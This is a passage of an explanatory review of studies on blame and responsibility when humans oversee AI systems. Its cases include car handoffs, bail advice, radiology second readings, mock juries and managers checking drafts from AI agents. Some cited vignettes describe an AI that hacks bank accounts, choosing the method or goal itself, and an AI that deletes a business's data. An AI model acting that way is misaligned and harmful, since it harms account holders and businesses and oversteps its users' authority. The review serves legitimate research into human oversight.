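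Participants' explanations help show why they were so strict. Many said that Robyn had accepted the duty to supervise by buying or driving such a car, and some pointed to the owner's manual. They inferred the duty from the role without asking whether anyone could perform it. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. Of the 250 participants, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

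### Taking over from a machine

Robyn's crash followed a handoff, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how people assign fault after handoffs and coined the term "fumble bias" for the tendency to put most of the blame on the person who receives the handoff.

In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about sixteen crashes that each happened after a car's AI handed control to the driver. The stories varied in how difficult the situation was, how long the driver had been in control and how much recent practice the driver had. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's) to 100 (definitely the AI's). The average was 12.5, far below the midpoint of 50 (d = 2.54). Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers (average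 12.5) and with the company that made the AI (average 15.4).

Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. They assigned all four mainly to the driver, and their answers did not differ significantly across the questions. People asked about a legal term may therefore answer the simpler question of whose fault it was.

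These effects are very large, but they don't establish a bias against humans who take over from machines. In some stories the driver had been driving for at least half an hour before the crash, and most people would blame the driver for it whatever had happened earlier. There was also no version in which a human handed over the car, so it is impossible to tell how much the machine affected blame.

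The second experiment fixed the latter problem. Avery asked 130 people about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 was more usual. The man could not pay and stayed in jail until the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the participants read that the judge had followed an AI's recommendation, and the other half read that the recommendation came from a human expert. In both versions, the judge had to review the case and could not rely on the recommendation alone.

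Readers blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI (mean rating 37.6) than when it was a human (46.8, d = 0.41), on a scale from 0 (the judge was definitely at fault) to 100 (the adviser definitely was). The judge had the same title, power and duty in both versions, so the nine-point difference came from the adviser. The effect is much smaller than in the car-crash results, but it is better evidence of fumble bias because the human adviser provides a baseline.

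Avery thinks people look for someone to blame who is capable of acting morally, and that a machine doesn't qualify. Readers rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18. Higher ratings tended to go with more fault, but the relationship was weak, with only about one extra point of fault for every ten extra points of moral capacity.

A follow-up with 80 people suggests that information can reduce the effect. Readers told about research on how handoffs disadvantage the recipient averaged 49.4, almost an even split, compared with 38.3 for the other readers (d = 0.48). The added text made it very clear that handoffs set people up to fail, so readers were nearly given the conclusion. The informed readers' answers also varied more, and Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge more after learning how badly people tend to perform.

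### In the loop or on the loop

Lay people seem to care much less than engineers and regulators about whether a person must approve each decision or merely has the chance to step in, according to *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymised abstract for a conference in Utrecht. In its experiment, 260 people read about a hospital where an AI system that sorts patients by urgency misclassified one of them, with fatal results. In one version a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, in another the nurse could intervene when necessary, and in a third the system ran without human control.

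Readers rated the nurse very similarly in the first two versions but sharply differently in the third (d above 1.39). Ratings of the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it followed the same pattern, with a smaller difference (d above 0.73). Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Moving a nurse from approving every decision to watching for bad ones would change the nurse's work considerably, but the public might not distinguish between the two roles when something went wrong.

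A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the system's design. In the good versions, the system responded to the considerations that the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood what it could and couldn't do. The bad versions did not meet these conditions. Bad design made readers hold the IT staff and the board more responsible, but it did not significantly change how responsible they held the nurse.

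"Pronounced", the abstract's word for the shift, seems too strong, since design quality accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 percent for the board. The more important result may be that people did not blame the nurse less when the system was badly designed. An operator who shows that a system was badly designed may persuade people to blame the designers as well, but not to blame the operator less.

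### People and machines that act independently

The humans in all these stories were supposed to supervise or correct a machine. When they have no such duty, the difference in blame between human and machine may disappear. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people about a human and a machine acting independently in driving, medicine and military decisions. Whichever broke a rule received more blame, and the effect was the same for both. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less.

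This fits the one-error crashes in Awad and colleagues' studies, where readers also blamed whoever had made the mistake. Together, the results suggest that part of the extra blame for humans comes from their duty to supervise, not just from being human. But the experiments used different stories and participants, which limits the comparison.

A change in control can shift blame much more than the switch from primary to secondary driver did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people to judge a case in which an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had told it only to make money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The ratings barely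 changed further when the AI chose the goal as well. The person was a "user" in every version, so the 37-point drop in their blame came from the change in control alone.

When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, readers consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Adding the developer to the story reduced how much readers saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one. Carro and Lagnado describe earlier research as mixed, citing several studies of automated driving in which people blamed the vehicle more than the human. Neither humans nor machines seem to receive more blame across all these settings.

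### How responsible overseers feel

An overseer's own sense of responsibility can differ from how much the public blames them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured this sense of responsibility in 274 people who watched over a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into ten emergencies. In each, the overseer saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

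In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to think about. When they then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale, those with only one action felt much less responsible than everyone else. The number of actions accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in the ranked answers. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation.

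Having two actions to choose from was enough to make people feel about as responsible as those with six, even though the AI had already ruled out most of the possibilities. People with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3 percent of their decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

The group that felt least responsible also made the best decisions, because in the first nine emergencies its only available action was the right one. Narrowing the choice to two actions did not significantly improve accuracy. The study therefore found a benefit only when the human had no choice to make. Faas and colleagues reasonably ask whether such an arrangement needs a human overseer.

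The results could also tempt an employer to add a useless second button just to keep the overseer feeling responsible. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". These buttons would be bad for the employer as well as the overseer, because feeling responsible doesn't prevent errors. The circuit-board inspectors in Cymek and colleagues' experiment felt as responsible as people working alone, but found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed.

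It is less clear whether the overseers who felt less responsible assigned more responsibility to the AI or its developer. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not either, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Nobody asked outsiders to judge the same overseers. If the public expected an "overseer" to prevent the crash while the overseer felt like a bystander, the result would be close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

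### Did any study change only the title?

None of these experiments gave readers the same duties, powers and events under two different titles. The table lists what each of them changed.

| Study | The human's role | What differed between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Primary or secondary driver | Title, duty and order of action together, and whether each driver was human |
| Beckers and colleagues | Driver | Length and cause of the distraction |
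| Avery, car crashes | Driver | Circumstances of the handoff |
| Avery, bail | Judge | Whether the adviser was human, and what readers knew about handoffs |
| *In the loop, out of sync* | Nurse | Power to approve or intervene, and quality of the design |
| Meier and colleagues | Person acting independently of a machine | Who broke a rule |
| Carro and Lagnado | User | Who chose the goal and the method |
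| Faas and colleagues | Overseer | Number of available actions |

Awad and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the title alone, but in their studies the title changed together with the duty and the order of action. Changing all three made little difference to blame. The title alone probably made little difference either, unless the duty or the order had an opposite effect that cancelled it out. But the titles "primary driver" and "secondary driver" both call the person a driver, so the result might not hold for a change from "driver" to "operator", or from "operator" to "reviewer".

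Vignettes might also underestimate the effect of titles, because a good vignette states what the person was supposed to do and was able to do. People who follow a real accident in the news often have to guess this from the person's title.

Researchers could test whether a job title affects blame by giving readers a short account of the Tempe crash that calls Vasquez an "operator", a "backup driver" or a "mission specialist", then repeating the experiment with a full description of her duties. If the title mattered only in the short account, companies could protect their staff from unfair blame by publishing what the job involves, whatever its title.

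### From mock judgements to juries

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the car made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. Avery also thought technology companies might have an advantage in the first cases to reach court. Such predictions matter for settlements too, because lawyers and insurers base their offers partly on what they think a jury would do. The *Benavides* verdict only partly fits these predictions, since the jury put most of the fault on the driver but still awarded large damages against Tesla.

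Blame ratings differ from the shares of fault a jury assigns. In the driving studies by Awad and by Beckers, readers rated each party separately and could give everyone 90 out of 100, whereas a jury's shares must add up to 100 percent. A small gap between two ratings, such as the 2.6 points in Awad's representative sample, therefore gives little reason to expect a lopsided verdict. Avery's scale forced readers to choose between two parties, which is closer to a verdict but may make the driver's share look larger than separate ratings would.

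Readers like to blame software, but it can't be a defendant in court, so any fault that jurors would have given it has to go to other parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that fault. They taught 199 Americans the basics of legal fault and gave each two cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

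In the first round, 36 percent of participants who passed a comprehension check assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. One participant assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. When the AI was excluded, the same participant raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45 percent but lowered the company's to 30 percent, even though the AI was the company's product.

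Such reversals were not typical. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company. But in many of those, the participant had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The user or the victim received more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgements (27 percent). A vignette in which participants rate the machine separately may therefore understate how much fault a court would assign to the human.

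Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their findings of fault to get the financial result they want. In some American states, victims who are at least half at fault receive nothing, so a juror who pities a victim has a reason to put the victim's share of fault at no more than 49 percent. Very few participants made this kind of adjustment. After learning about a rule with a threshold, they moved across it in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned about rules without one.

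Real juries may behave differently from mock juries. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar compensation. Other differences between the states could explain the pattern. But unlike mock jurors, real jurors know that an injured person's compensation depends on their answer.

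Real jurors also hear much more than a one-paragraph vignette. A plaintiff's lawyer can call an expert on automation complacency, and the carmaker's lawyer can show that the driver ignored repeated warnings. Avery's follow-up suggests that the expert could make a difference, but the experiment included no opposing argument. Research on ordinary lawsuits gives companies less reason for confidence than these vignettes do. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the legal scholar Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

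The make-up of the jury could also affect who gets blamed. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who believed more strongly in perfect automation blamed a human analyst less and the AI more when their joint work went wrong. The finding is preliminary because the study had only 48 participants, but it would give both sides a reason to ask potential jurors what they expect of machines.

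None of these experiments had people deliberate in a group. Avery notes that research on deliberation is inconsistent, although there is good evidence that discussion can push groups towards a more extreme version of their members' existing views. Twelve jurors who each lean slightly against the driver could therefore reach a much harsher verdict than their average rating suggests.

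## Radiologists who read a scan before or after the AI

Mock jurors judge a radiologist who looks at a scan once differently from one who looks twice, whereas readers of the hospital vignettes hardly distinguished between a nurse who had to approve an AI's decisions and one who could only step in. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, have the same title and legal duty either way, so the difference in jurors' judgments comes from how the hospital arranges the radiologists' work with the AI. There is much less evidence that the arrangement jurors prefer also catches more disease.

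### Three ways to work beside an AI

A sole reader examines the scan without AI. A checker sees the AI's result before the scan or together with it, and decides whether to accept the result. An independent reader records an opinion, then sees the AI's result and re-examines the scan.

A doctor can switch between these roles within a week while keeping the same job title. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes radiologists who used software to find bleeding on head scans. On the day and late shifts, junior doctors and their seniors saw the software's results immediately. After midnight, the junior doctors wrote preliminary reports without them, and a senior radiologist used the results when checking those reports the next morning.

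*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that had introduced an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of these findings in the first year but only 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. It isn't possible to tell which from the records, because only 3.8 percent of patients had another scan within 30 days that might show whether the AI or the radiologist had been right.

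Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's findings and others accepted nearly all of them. A radiologist's agreement rate also doesn't show how carefully they check the findings. One group moved the mouse over only 8 percent of alerts and another over 45 percent, yet both agreed with the AI's findings 81 percent of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was vetting it.

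### How jurors judged a missed brain bleed

An experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025 had American adults act as jurors in malpractice cases. The 1,334 participants were aged 18 to 89 and had English as their main language, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases the researchers wrote. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

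Each case came in five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the researchers told some participants how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. So the radiologist's defence was only slightly stronger when the AI had agreed, but much weaker when it had disagreed.

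Knowing the AI's error rate changed these judgements. When the radiologist and the AI have both missed something, the relevant figure is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and ten of those patients have a bleed, the rate is 1 percent. When participants were told this rate, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed missed by a generally reliable AI must be hard to see. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, said that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it.

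Bernstein thinks jurors penalise radiologists because they imagine that AI is magic and gets everything right. But a juror who knows that AI makes mistakes could still blame a radiologist for dismissing an alert, because it was a reason to look harder and an extra chance to avoid the mistake. An alert is a weaker reason to look harder when more alerts are false, so a jury that never hears the error rates is missing relevant evidence.

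Bernstein's group then tested the radiologist's role more directly in an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case used in the experiment. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no evidence of a bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

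In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The researchers told all participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, then asked whether this one had met that duty. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read the second.

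| What participants read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI (2025) | 56% |
| AI also missed it (2025) | 50% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed (2025) | about a third |
| AI found it (2025) | nearly three-quarters |
| AI found it, radiologist looked once (2026) | 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist looked twice (2026) | 53% |

The gap between one reading and two is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A second reading seems to remove most or all of the penalty for contradicting the AI, since 53 percent is close to the result without AI. That comparison is between two experiments, but both used the same case, and the share siding with the patient after an ignored alert was almost identical in both.

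The two versions differed in the number of readings as well as their order. No juror read about a radiologist who looked twice after the alert, so jurors may have been rewarding extra effort rather than an independent first opinion. They may also have thought that a radiologist who looked only once had dismissed the alert. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this fits poorly because the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions.

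Reading a scan twice may give radiologists more freedom to disagree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says they currently have strong incentives not to disagree, because if they are wrong, it will count against them in court. This caution leads to unnecessary scans and tests for patients. If two readings make an honest disagreement easier to defend, some patients may avoid those tests.

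The protection might not last, though, because the participants had to compare the radiologist with what radiologists ordinarily do. If most hospitals adopted two readings, a radiologist who read twice would only be meeting the usual standard, and one who read once would look worse than they would today.

The result may also be specific to the United States. Earlier American experiments found that lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, set out to test whether the same is true in legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. These experts know how often alerts are false, and may care more about what was visible on the scan than about how many times the radiologist looked.

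### Does deciding first make doctors more accurate?

AuntMinnie reported that Bernstein and colleagues presumed reading a scan twice would also improve diagnosis. In theory, a doctor who has already formed an opinion is less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, or give it too much weight because it came first.

A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 casts doubt on this. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answers. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. They then made it steadily worse, so that it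 was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. In the later blocks they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than the decide-first group's initial answers.

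Those initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the decide-first group must often have given up a correct answer. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its verdict abandoned a correct answer. The decide-first group got 52 percent of its final answers right in that block, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's verdict first.

The trial gives no support to the idea that deciding first helps, but it does not establish that deciding first does harm. The gap in the last block was little more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied so widely that a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09.

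Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants in the decide-first group became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

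In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. This may have confused people, so the drop in that block can't be attributed to the AI's verdicts alone. Real systems may also fail less abruptly, which could make the failure harder to notice.

Doctors who read first can instead stick too firmly to their own opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's results along with the image, and others only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their answers. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

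Seeing the AI's results first produced only marginal gains in this experiment, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. Deciding before seeing the AI's results did not take measurably longer, although Bernstein expects two readings to add time. The order made very little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

It is unclear why the veterinary radiologists kept their first answers while the heart-sound participants abandoned theirs. Expertise may be the reason, because the veterinarians were specialists doing their usual work, whereas nearly half of the heart-sound participants reported no professional experience. A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, fits this explanation. Inexperienced readers judged scans unremarkable in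 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. But experience did not affect the results in the heart-sound trial.

As with Cymek's pairs of inspectors, a second opinion adds little if a doctor and an AI fail on the same cases, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026). The paper notes that cognitive forcing techniques, which are meant to make people think before settling on an answer, had already failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a trial with medical students.

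### Breast screening

The best evidence for reading first comes from German breast screening, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied about 462,000 women at 12 sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

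Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, so doctors can evidently change their minds after committing to an answer. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although another human reader might have caught some of those cancers. Overall, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests.

The study compared screening with AI to screening without it, so it can't show that reading first is better than seeing the alert first. Radiologists also chose which mammograms to read with the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for that choice. The first readings weren't fully independent either, because the software had already labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the worklist. The radiologists rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts, and it will take years of follow-up to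 learn how many of those women had cancer.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Scottish service, in Aberdeen, where two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI disagreed, a panel of two or three readers reviewed the mammogram. The panels looked at 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

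Showing readers the AI's results from the start is most dangerous when the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported an eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined 60 cases, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI did not mark. The median reader detected 71 percent of these alone but 39 percent with the AI. With the AI, readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

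Some of that drop may reflect a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round. The readers also raised fewer false alarms on healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked than they had on the same mammograms without AI. In signal detection terms, their criterion may have shifted as well as their attention. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the order of the rounds could also have contributed.

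Bernstein's laboratory had studied the same danger before its juror experiments. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the images. Bernstein later told AJMC that an AI's mistake can lead radiologists to misread cases they had read correctly without it.

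### When the label belongs to the first reader

One mammography experiment came unusually close to isolating the effect of a label, though the label described the first reader, not the person checking. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist, but the marks always appeared as identical boxes. The second readers learned who had made the marks in only a random half of the cases.

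Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6 percent when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison in the results also includes human first readers. Either way, information about the first reader changed how second readers checked, even though the scan, the marks and the second reader's powers stayed the same.

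The second readers were also more willing to correct the AI than to correct a colleague. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading. But the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and final accuracy was lower after an AI's reading (81 percent) than after a human's (85 percent). The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Cancers were far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, which may have kept everyone more alert.

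### Can the two kinds of evidence be compared?

Reading first protected the radiologist from blame in the juror experiments but did not protect participants from error in the heart-sound trial. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies involved different people, tasks and situations. The radiologist in the jurors' story was wrong and the AI was right, whereas in the heart-sound trial the AI became less and less reliable while the physicians' own first answers held steady. The trial therefore can't show whether a second reading would have saved the stroke patient.

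The experiment with veterinary radiologists is closer to the jurors' case, because its AI usually diagnosed more accurately than the radiologists did. If radiologists who treat people also cling to their first answers, reading a scan twice could make them more likely to dismiss a correct alert, and make jurors more forgiving when they do. This is a real possibility, but it hasn't been established. The order hardly mattered for life-threatening findings, which would include a brain bleed, and the German radiologists accepted almost half of their alerts.

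Jurors might also judge a double reading differently when the AI is wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees a bleed and records it, then deletes it because the AI has called the scan normal. The first reading would be the patient's best evidence, since it would prove that the radiologist had the right answer and abandoned it. The Nature Health experiment included no case in which the AI missed the abnormality, so it is unknown whether reading twice would help or hurt the defence in such a case.

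The mammography readers did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed, but jurors were relatively lenient when a radiologist and an AI missed the same thing, especially if the jurors knew the AI's error rate. Jurors were harshest when a radiologist overruled a correct alert. If radiologists checking an AI wanted only to avoid being sued, they would accept its alerts and worry less about the scans it had cleared, which are the ones where an attentive human could add most.

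A fairer test would have radiologists read the same scans under each arrangement, as Bernstein recommends for measuring accuracy, and then show jurors some of the resulting errors. Jurors would also need to know what each reading involved. In Aberdeen, 63 percent of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. Most of those quick decisions were probably sound, since fewer than 1 percent of the reviewed mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis, and three of the 11 cancers came from reviews that short. The mock jurors heard only that the radiologist had looked twice, but a real jury could see from the software's log that the second look lasted 20 seconds.

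## Managers and engineers who approve the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as editing code or scheduling a payment, as well as answer questions. Companies usually have a person approve at least some of an agent's actions, often a manager or engineer who used to do the work themselves. Radiologists know they are checking software, but some companies present an agent to office managers as a colleague by giving it a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. That makes the manager a supervisor instead of a user, even if the task of reviewing and approving drafts stays the same.

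### An AI tool or an AI employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors are at the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Twenty-three percent of the managers said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow, and 31 percent said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The paper gives the example of an imaginary finance agent, Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and gets a monthly performance review. A human manager must still approve each payment before it is made.

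About a week after the survey, the managers could take part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to check up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee they supervised.

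These labels described whoever wrote the drafts, but each also implied a role for the manager, much as the name "Autopilot" implied one for the driver. The documents, the time limit and the manager's formal authority to make the final decision were the same in every version.

### How the researchers scored a review

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which falls when a reviewer misses errors and also when the reviewer raises false alarms. It combines precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors, with recall, the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags:

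F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 30 errors. One manager flags 15 passages, 10 of which are real errors, so her precision is 10/15 (0.67), her recall is 10/30 (0.33), and her F1 score is 0.44. A colleague also raises five false alarms but finds only eight errors, so his precision is 8/13 (0.62), his recall is 8/30 (0.27), and his F1 score is 0.37. Finding two fewer errors therefore lowers the F1 score by about 0.07, which is close to the drop that made the study well known.

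### What the managers did

The analysis included the 813 managers who passed an attention check, out of 857 who completed the experiment. Across all 813, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Managers who checked the AI employee's drafts had an average F1 score within half a point of the tool group's.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose own organisations listed AI agents on a chart. When the drafts came from an AI employee, these managers were about 7 points less accurate and asked for further review 22 percentage points more often. When they divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI, they also assigned about 9 points less to themselves.

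| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for further review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | 0% |

*Managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart. The AI tool column gives averages, and the other columns add the effects that Wiles and colleagues estimated in March 2026.*

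In the full sample, managers who thought a person had written the drafts were no more accurate than the tool group, so the higher score in the last column may be due to chance.

In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests for review as "passing the buck." That description is only partly fair to the managers. When asking had no consequences, 98 percent of the comparison group asked for another reviewer, so the researchers added stakes. A manager who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers in the subgroup caught only 37 percent on average even when checking a tool's drafts, so most of them were right to ask. Managers checking the AI employee's drafts made the choice that matched their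 performance about 17 points more often than managers checking the tool's drafts.

An extra review might make the final document better than one careful check would have, but the experiment can't show this because nobody carried out the further reviews. The benefit would depend on whether the next reviewer looks afresh, as Cymek's pairs of inspectors did when they could not see each other's marks. Managers also have a self-protective reason to ask for another review. A later version of the paper, which Heil (2026) discusses in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, notes that this "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone" and so may reduce the manager's blame for any errors.

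### How strong is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, as in the original survey, it contained about 190 people, or just over 60 for each description of the drafter. The accuracy result is based on even fewer people, because 100 managers did not submit a scorable review. The published standard errors imply that the true drop in accuracy could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points.

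Researchers often register a study in advance so that readers can tell planned comparisons from ones chosen after seeing the data. Wiles and colleagues registered theirs on January 6, 2026, three days before the experiment began. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds of outcome and describes how the researchers would balance the groups by field, frequency of review and use of AI, but it does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, but Heil reports that the split by organisation chart was not the main split in the plan.

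The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a planned test of the main effect would be. The March draft reports more than 20 outcomes, so a few will probably look significant by chance. The increase in requests for review is the least likely to be due to chance. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker, because the difference between managers with and without agents on their charts was significant only at the 10 percent level.

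The researchers singled out managers who see AI agents on their company's org chart because, they argue, these managers find "AI employee" a believable category, while it is just a phrase to people whose companies have no such thing. Managers answered the question about org charts before the experiment, so the story they read about ALEX-3 can't have influenced their answers.

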